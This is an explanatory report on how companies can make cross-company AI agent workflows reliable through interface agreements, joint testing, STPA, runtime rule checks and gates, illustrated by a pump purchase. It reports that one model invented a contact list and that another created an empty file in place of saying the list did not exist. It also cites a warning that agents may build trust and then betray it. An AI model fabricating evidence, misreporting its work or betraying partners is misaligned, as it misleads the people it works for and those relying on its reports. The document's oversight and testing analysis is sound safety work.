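When every message passes through one agent, its mistakes reach everyone. If the orchestrator mistakes Friday for the dispatch date, the supplier, the haulier and the fitters all receive the same wrong plan, and their answers will agree despite the error. If the agents dealt with each other directly, the fitters' agent might ask the haulier's agent when the pumps would arrive and discover that the dates conflict. An outage at the orchestrator's vendor also stops the whole purchase, and an attacker who takes control of the orchestrator can influence every agent that trusts it.

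However, a central fault is easier to find, because one log contains the whole sequence, and correcting it once corrects it for everyone. Much of the work also doesn't need a language model. An ordinary program can add up invoices, compare two dates and stop a conversation after 20 turns, the same way every time. Giving it those jobs would lower h. The other agents should also keep their own checks. A payment agent that always checks for finance's approval would protect the manufacturer from its own orchestrator's mistakes.

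The power that comes with running the orchestrator is harder to spread out. Vendor A, which built the orchestrator, may also sell a freight agent, and it gains when the orchestrator compares hauliers and picks that agent. Any bias need not be deliberate. Vendor A may have tested its orchestrator more with its own agents, so that they fit its message formats and look more reliable. The orchestrator also receives every supplier's offers, which would be valuable to a vendor that competes with some of those suppliers.

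The same worry arose about Boeing in the Future Combat Systems programme. Francis cites a warning from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation, that the government can't expect a contractor to put the government's interests above its own financial interests. In response, the Army kept a veto over the choice of suppliers.

The manufacturer could similarly have the orchestrator record which offers it rejected and why, and have a person review a sample. It could also rerun the comparison on old quotes with the vendors' names removed, to see whether the winners change. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Ke and colleagues tested for such favouritism, so their results don't show how common it is. A marketplace that sells no agents of its own would have less reason to favour anyone, but it would hold the power and information that vendor A has now.

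### Who owns the agents

In the experiments, the researchers ran every agent, gave them all the same goal and could change any of them between runs. Those teams of agents come closest to Maier's directed systems. If one company owned all four agents in the pump purchase, the results would apply to it fairly well. The company could make every agent keep compatible logs, show its evidence and obey the orchestrator's stop order. It would still have to test whether the orchestrator caught more errors than it made.

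An orchestrator has less power in Maier's other types. In an acknowledged system it can point out conflicts between the companies but can't settle them. In a collaborative system, such as the pump purchase, the supplier has no duty to follow the orchestrator's plan. In a virtual system the orchestrator can do little more than choose whom to deal with and refuse bad offers.

A more realistic design has an orchestrator in each company. The manufacturer's orchestrator keeps the running total and gets finance's approval, and the supplier's checks the stock before anyone promises it. *When Does Hierarchy Help?* describes similar hybrid designs, in which self-contained units keep their autonomy within a larger cooperating group. Each orchestrator has real authority over the agents beneath it but none over the other orchestrator, so the two companies must agree on what "confirmed" means, who may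 cancel a late order and what evidence comes with a stock figure.

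## Interface agreements and joint testing

The manufacturer and the supplier can put those points in a written interface agreement, then run their agents together to check whether both follow it. Each company has probably tested its own agent already, but with a simulated partner that reflects its own engineers' assumptions. If the manufacturer's engineers think "deadline" means arrival, their simulated sales agent will use the word that way too. The orchestrator will pass that test, and the mismatch will appear only in a run with the real sales agent.

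### What a joint test has to cover

Reid and colleagues advise companies to assemble all the agents in the configuration they plan to use and run them in a sandbox for many rounds. The companies would start with few agents and few permitted actions, then add more as they gain confidence. They would also cause faults at the handoffs on purpose. For the pump purchase, the tests could include these:

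| Deliberate fault | The workflow passes if |
|---|---|
| The order says "Friday" but not whether that means dispatch or arrival | The sales agent asks |
| The pump and freight invoices are each under €50,000 but total €50,600 | No more than €50,000 leaves the account |
| The sales agent's reply gets lost, so the orchestrator sends the order again | The supplier books one order |
| Finance withdraws its approval after the order | The payment agent refuses to pay |
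| The supplier reports 200 pumps dispatched and the haulier reports 140 collected | Payment stops and a person finds out why |

A badly designed test can hide failures. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* points out that if the instructions name the agent that has a document, the test can't show whether the orchestrator would have looked for it. Matching records also don't show that the agents reached the best available deal. In that study's contract negotiations, 73 of 175 valid agreements had matching records but could have been improved for one side without hurting the other. A joint test therefore needs a separate score for each agent, based on what its own principal wanted.

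One successful run is also weak evidence, because the agents' output is partly random. If a failure affects a share f of runs, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

A failure that affects one run in ten takes 29 test runs to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. A failure that affects one run in a hundred takes 299, and one that affects one in a thousand takes 2,995. These figures assume that the runs are independent and that the test orders resemble real ones.

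Telecoms engineers test in stages for similar reasons. A US Commerce Department laboratory ran the 5G Challenge with the Defense Department in 2022 and 2023. Each vendor first connected its part of a mobile network to equipment that imitated the rest. Parts that passed then had to work with other vendors' real products.

The A2A version test on Google's developer forum was much smaller, and all its software came from one project, so it provides little evidence about agents from different vendors.

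### How carmakers divide safety work

Carmakers buy brakes, sensors and software from many suppliers. ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of cars' electrical and electronic systems. It requires a carmaker and a supplier that share safety work to make a *development interface agreement*, which assigns each safety task, such as analysing hazards or testing the finished brakes, to one of the companies and lists the documents they must exchange. If CMS and CGI Federal had made an agreement like this, they would probably have discovered before HealthCare.gov's launch that they disagreed about who was the integrator.

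Some suppliers develop a part before they know which car it will go into. The standard calls such a part a *safety element out of context*, and the supplier must write down what it assumes about the rest of the car. For example, a chip maker might assume that a separate circuit will restart the chip if it freezes. A company that puts the chip into a braking system must confirm that the system has such a circuit. If the system lacks one, the company has to change its design, get the chip changed or show that the difference is harmless.

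A vendor that sells an agent to thousands of companies is in the same position as the chip maker. Vendor B doesn't know whose orchestrators will send orders to its sales agent, but it could publish the agent's assumptions, such as "a deadline is a dispatch date" and "quotes exclude freight". The manufacturer would then check whether its orchestrator's messages satisfy each assumption, which they must for the link between the agents to be sound.

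The method only partly applies to AI agents, because nobody can list every assumption built into a language model's behavior the way engineers can list the temperatures and voltages a chip tolerates. Engineers also need to check that the software follows the written agreement. The Mars Climate Orbiter's specification named the right unit, but the software used the wrong one.

### A short agreement for the pumps

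The manufacturer, the supplier and the haulier could agree on these terms before the first order. The times and amounts are only examples.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Meanings | "Deadline" is the day by which all the goods must reach the delivery address. "Confirmed" means that the supplier has reserved the stock and must deliver it. "Price" covers goods and freight, in euros. |
| Limits | Every message that passes on an order repeats the quantity, deadline, agreed price, required approvals and expiry of the authority. An agent may tighten these limits but not loosen or omit them. |
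| Evidence | A stock figure comes with the warehouse record and the time of the count. |
| Delays and cancellation | An agent that expects a delay tells the orchestrator within 30 minutes. Only the orchestrator may cancel. Silence is not consent. |
| Records | Each company logs every message with the order ID, the time, the agent's model and version, and the authority used. |
| Updates | Each company gives 14 days' notice before changing its agent's model, instructions or tools, except for urgent security fixes. The new version repeats the joint test first. |
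| Assumptions | Each company lists what its agent assumes about the others. The manufacturer, as integrator, confirms every item. |

The agreement omits the manufacturer's €50,000 cap because the supplier shouldn't see it. The payment agent enforces the cap. The update clause is the hardest to keep, because the supplier can promise 14 days' notice only if vendor B promises it the same.

### Finding missing terms with STPA

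An agreement covers only the dangers its authors thought of. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at MIT, helps engineers search for others. It suits agent workflows because it can find losses that happen while every component works properly, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) explains. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) counts four steps:

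1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards, or dangerous states, that could lead to them.
2. Map who controls what, and what feedback each controller receives.
3. Find the ways in which each control action could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe action.

In the pump purchase, one loss is paying for pumps that arrive too late to use. The hazard is that money leaves the account while the delivery is in doubt. One control action that should prevent this is the orchestrator's instruction to the payment agent to hold a payment. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) gives four ways in which a control action can be unsafe:

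| Unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The lorry breaks down, but the orchestrator doesn't hold the payment |
| Provided when it causes a hazard | The orchestrator holds the payment for an order that is on time, so the supplier won't release the pumps |
| Wrong time or order | The hold arrives after the payment has gone out |
| Wrong duration | The hold expires after a day, while the delivery is still in doubt |

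The first row illustrates the fourth step. The supplier arranged the transport, so the freight agent reports the breakdown to the sales agent, which starts looking for another lorry. The orchestrator's records still show the order as on time, so the orchestrator does not hold the payment, and the payment agent sends it that evening. Each agent has followed its instructions, but none has told the orchestrator about the delay. To prevent this, the draft agreement requires the freight agent to tell the orchestrator directly.

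Researchers have begun to apply STPA to language-model agents. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) analysed an agent that reschedules meetings and could reveal a private medical appointment in an email to colleagues. To prevent this, they wrote a rule that blocks private details from reaching anyone who isn't attending the event. A program searched a formal model of the agent for sequences of steps that leaked private data, and found some without the rule and none with it. The team had not yet tried the rule on a working agent.

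In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a generic AI company that they reconstructed from public documents. They found that slow monitoring can make a correct intervention useless, as when a hold arrives after the payment. They also warned that different analysts may identify different hazards from the same sources, so the manufacturer and the supplier could benefit from each doing the analysis and comparing results.

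*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes hazards that STPA revealed in a safety-analysis tool that used a language model, including an unlogged model call and a pair of documents from different model versions that nobody noticed were mismatched. The agreement's terms on records would help with both. These analyses show that STPA can find plausible hazards in agent systems, but they do not yet show that companies using it have fewer failures.

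### Who can apply which controls

The manufacturer can change its own agents, but it needs the other companies' consent for a shared vocabulary or a joint test. Reid and colleagues sort their controls for dealings between companies by whether one company can act alone or needs the others to agree.

| Who can apply them | Examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The deploying company | Fixed message formats, few permissions, human approval of large or irreversible deals, tests against simulated partners | About one failure in three in MAST involved misalignment between agents, and GitHub's engineers blame such failures on missing structure |
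| The companies together, by agreement | Shared vocabulary, joint tests, incident reports, rules for disputes | Mostly reasoning and analogy, such as the shared rules that let airlines cross borders |
| The operator of shared infrastructure | Enforced message formats, verified identities, linked logs, a shared test environment, a delay before deals become final | Precedents such as the automatic pauses on stock exchanges |

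Most of this evidence shows that the failures happen but doesn't measure how well the controls prevent them. The handoff experiments provide stronger tests of individual controls. For example, attaching an employee's verified permissions to a request stopped the leaks in EAIR, and passing on a blocker unchanged prevented forbidden actions. The agents in these experiments all worked inside one simulated company, so the results don't show whether a second company would carry out its part of a control.

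Reid and colleagues also describe a failure among agents from several vendors in AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name instead of reporting that the list didn't exist. Other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for it over four days, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

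Using different vendors' models did not prevent this. Labeling the file with its creator and source might have helped, but nobody tested that.

### Rules that run with the agents

Companies can turn some terms of an agreement into a program that checks an agent's actions as it works. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, write such rules in temporal logic, which describes the order of events. Two rules for the pump purchase would be

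¬pay U approve

G(cancel → F notify)

The first rule bars the agent from making a payment until finance approves. The second requires a notice at some point after every cancellation. The program can enforce the first rule by blocking early payments. For the second, it can only remind the agent and record a failure if the session ends without a notice, because until then the notice might still come. A rule that the notice must be the agent's next action after a cancellation is easier to enforce, because the program can block any other action.

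Each of these contracts lists what the agent guarantees separately from what it assumes about its surroundings. A breach report therefore shows whether the agent failed to meet its guarantee or received something outside those assumptions.

Xiao and colleagues tested the program on simulated customer service in seven fields, including banking and health care. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
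|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | None |
| Rules in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| A second model judges every action | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| Rule-checking program | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The program blocked as many forbidden tasks as the second model without stopping much legitimate work. With a weaker Gemini model, it blocked 98%, while rules in the instructions blocked 45%. This is good evidence for enforcing clear rules outside the model. But the benchmark supplied exact procedures, and each test involved supervising one agent's tool calls, not a link between two vendors' agents. The program also grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the three researchers work.

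### Gates that stop a workflow when records disagree

A gate is a check that decides whether a workflow may continue. It is most useful before a *commit*, when a change takes effect in a database. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of gate. Acceptance gates let a result through to the next stage, repair gates send a problem back for correction, and a last gate stops the workflow if neither is enough.

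Several 2026 designs place gates there. *XFlow* (2026) checks a group of proposed changes before later steps can see them. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (2026) traces an action's authority back to the original grant. The system in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) compares the result of an action with what somebody approved. It can undo a change that is still pending, but once the change has taken effect, it can only block the steps that depend on it. A gate for the pump purchase therefore has to compare the supplier's and haulier's records before payment.

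*Maat* (Elina, 2026) tested gates between agents in six simulated workflows, including insurance claims and hospital triage. The teams had 6 to 15 agents, and the study ran 522 trials with planted errors. At each gate, an ordinary program compared the handoff with a record of what the workflow was allowed to do. The program found one product priced at €27.99, €21.99 and €19.99 in three marketplaces, and it stopped an insurance payout of €1,310 that should have been €810.

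The gates stopped 94 runs:

| Reason for the stop | Runs |
|---|---|
| A planted error | 45 |
| A real error that nobody had planted | 13 |
| A decision that needed a person | 1 |
| A false alarm | 35 |

Most of the false alarms came from a safety setting that carried over from earlier trials and made the checks too strict. Others came from correct answers that looked empty, such as when a patient had no allergies. The paper's first version had counted many false alarms as successes. When Elina counted them as failed work, teams with gates did worse than teams without gates in four of the six workflows. Elina has since fixed the faults and replayed the saved outputs, but has not reported a new live test. Because Elina works for the company that makes the product, the published correction is more credible than the original figures.

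False alarms will matter more as agents improve. Let d be the share of handoffs with an error, c the share of errors the gate catches and a the share of correct handoffs it stops by mistake. The share of stops that are justified is

dc / (dc + (1 − d)a)

Suppose a check catches 60% of faulty handoffs and wrongly stops 2% of correct ones. If 5% of handoffs contain errors, 61% of the stops are justified. If errors fall to 1%, only 23% are. People who see mostly false alarms may start to approve everything. Badly fitted rules can push the false alarm rate well above 2%. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study in which general rules raised alarms in 29.3% of harmless runs.

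A gate that raises no alarm may also have failed. Elina points out that a gate can stay silent because the error never occurred, an earlier gate stopped the run first, an agent corrected the error, or the gate's rule reads the wrong field. Companies should therefore plant errors to test their gates as well as their agents. All of Elina's agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, so the results don't show how gates perform when agents come from different vendors.

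### Cost, secrecy, updates and unknown partners

Joint tests are expensive, especially when hundreds of runs have to involve several companies. They would rarely be worth the money for a single order of pumps, but they may be for regular trade. If the companies expect 100 orders, and testing prevents a €5,000 loss in 2% of them, it saves 100 × 0.02 × €5,000 = €10,000. They can also test the payment and cancellation steps first, where mistakes cost most, and leave the rest to simple gates.

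Companies may also refuse to reveal how their agents work. A joint test doesn't require them to, because each company can run its agent on its own servers with invented prices and stock. Reid and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs that let an agent show, for example, that its principal has enough money without revealing the balance. But some secrets affect the outcome. If the supplier's agent gives scarce pumps to larger customers first, the manufacturer may not find out until there is a shortage. Gates can be secret too, as with Elina's company, which doesn't publish how its system builds its rules, so outsiders can't fully reproduce its decisions.

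A test result may not hold after an update. If four vendors each update their agents once a month, the workflow changes about once a week, which is too often to repeat all 299 runs. The companies can instead run each new version on a small set of past orders and look for changed answers, saving the full test for new models and for changes to payment or cancellation. Gates stay in place between tests, and the unchanged 98% in the study by Xiao and colleagues suggests that some rules can still work after a change of model. An unannounced update would still go untested, so the agreement requires notice of updates and a version number in every log.

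Companies can't test in advance with partners their agents meet only at run time. Reid and colleagues suggest simulating a range of possible partners, including copies of the company's own agent, but they consider this less valid than a joint test. The manufacturer could publish standard terms and have its orchestrator refuse any supplier whose agent doesn't accept them. It could also limit the value of a first order and pay only on delivery. A series of successful small orders would be some evidence that the supplier's agent is reliable, but not enough to remove the limit. Reid and colleagues warn of "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds trust over many deals and breaks its word when the most money is at stake.
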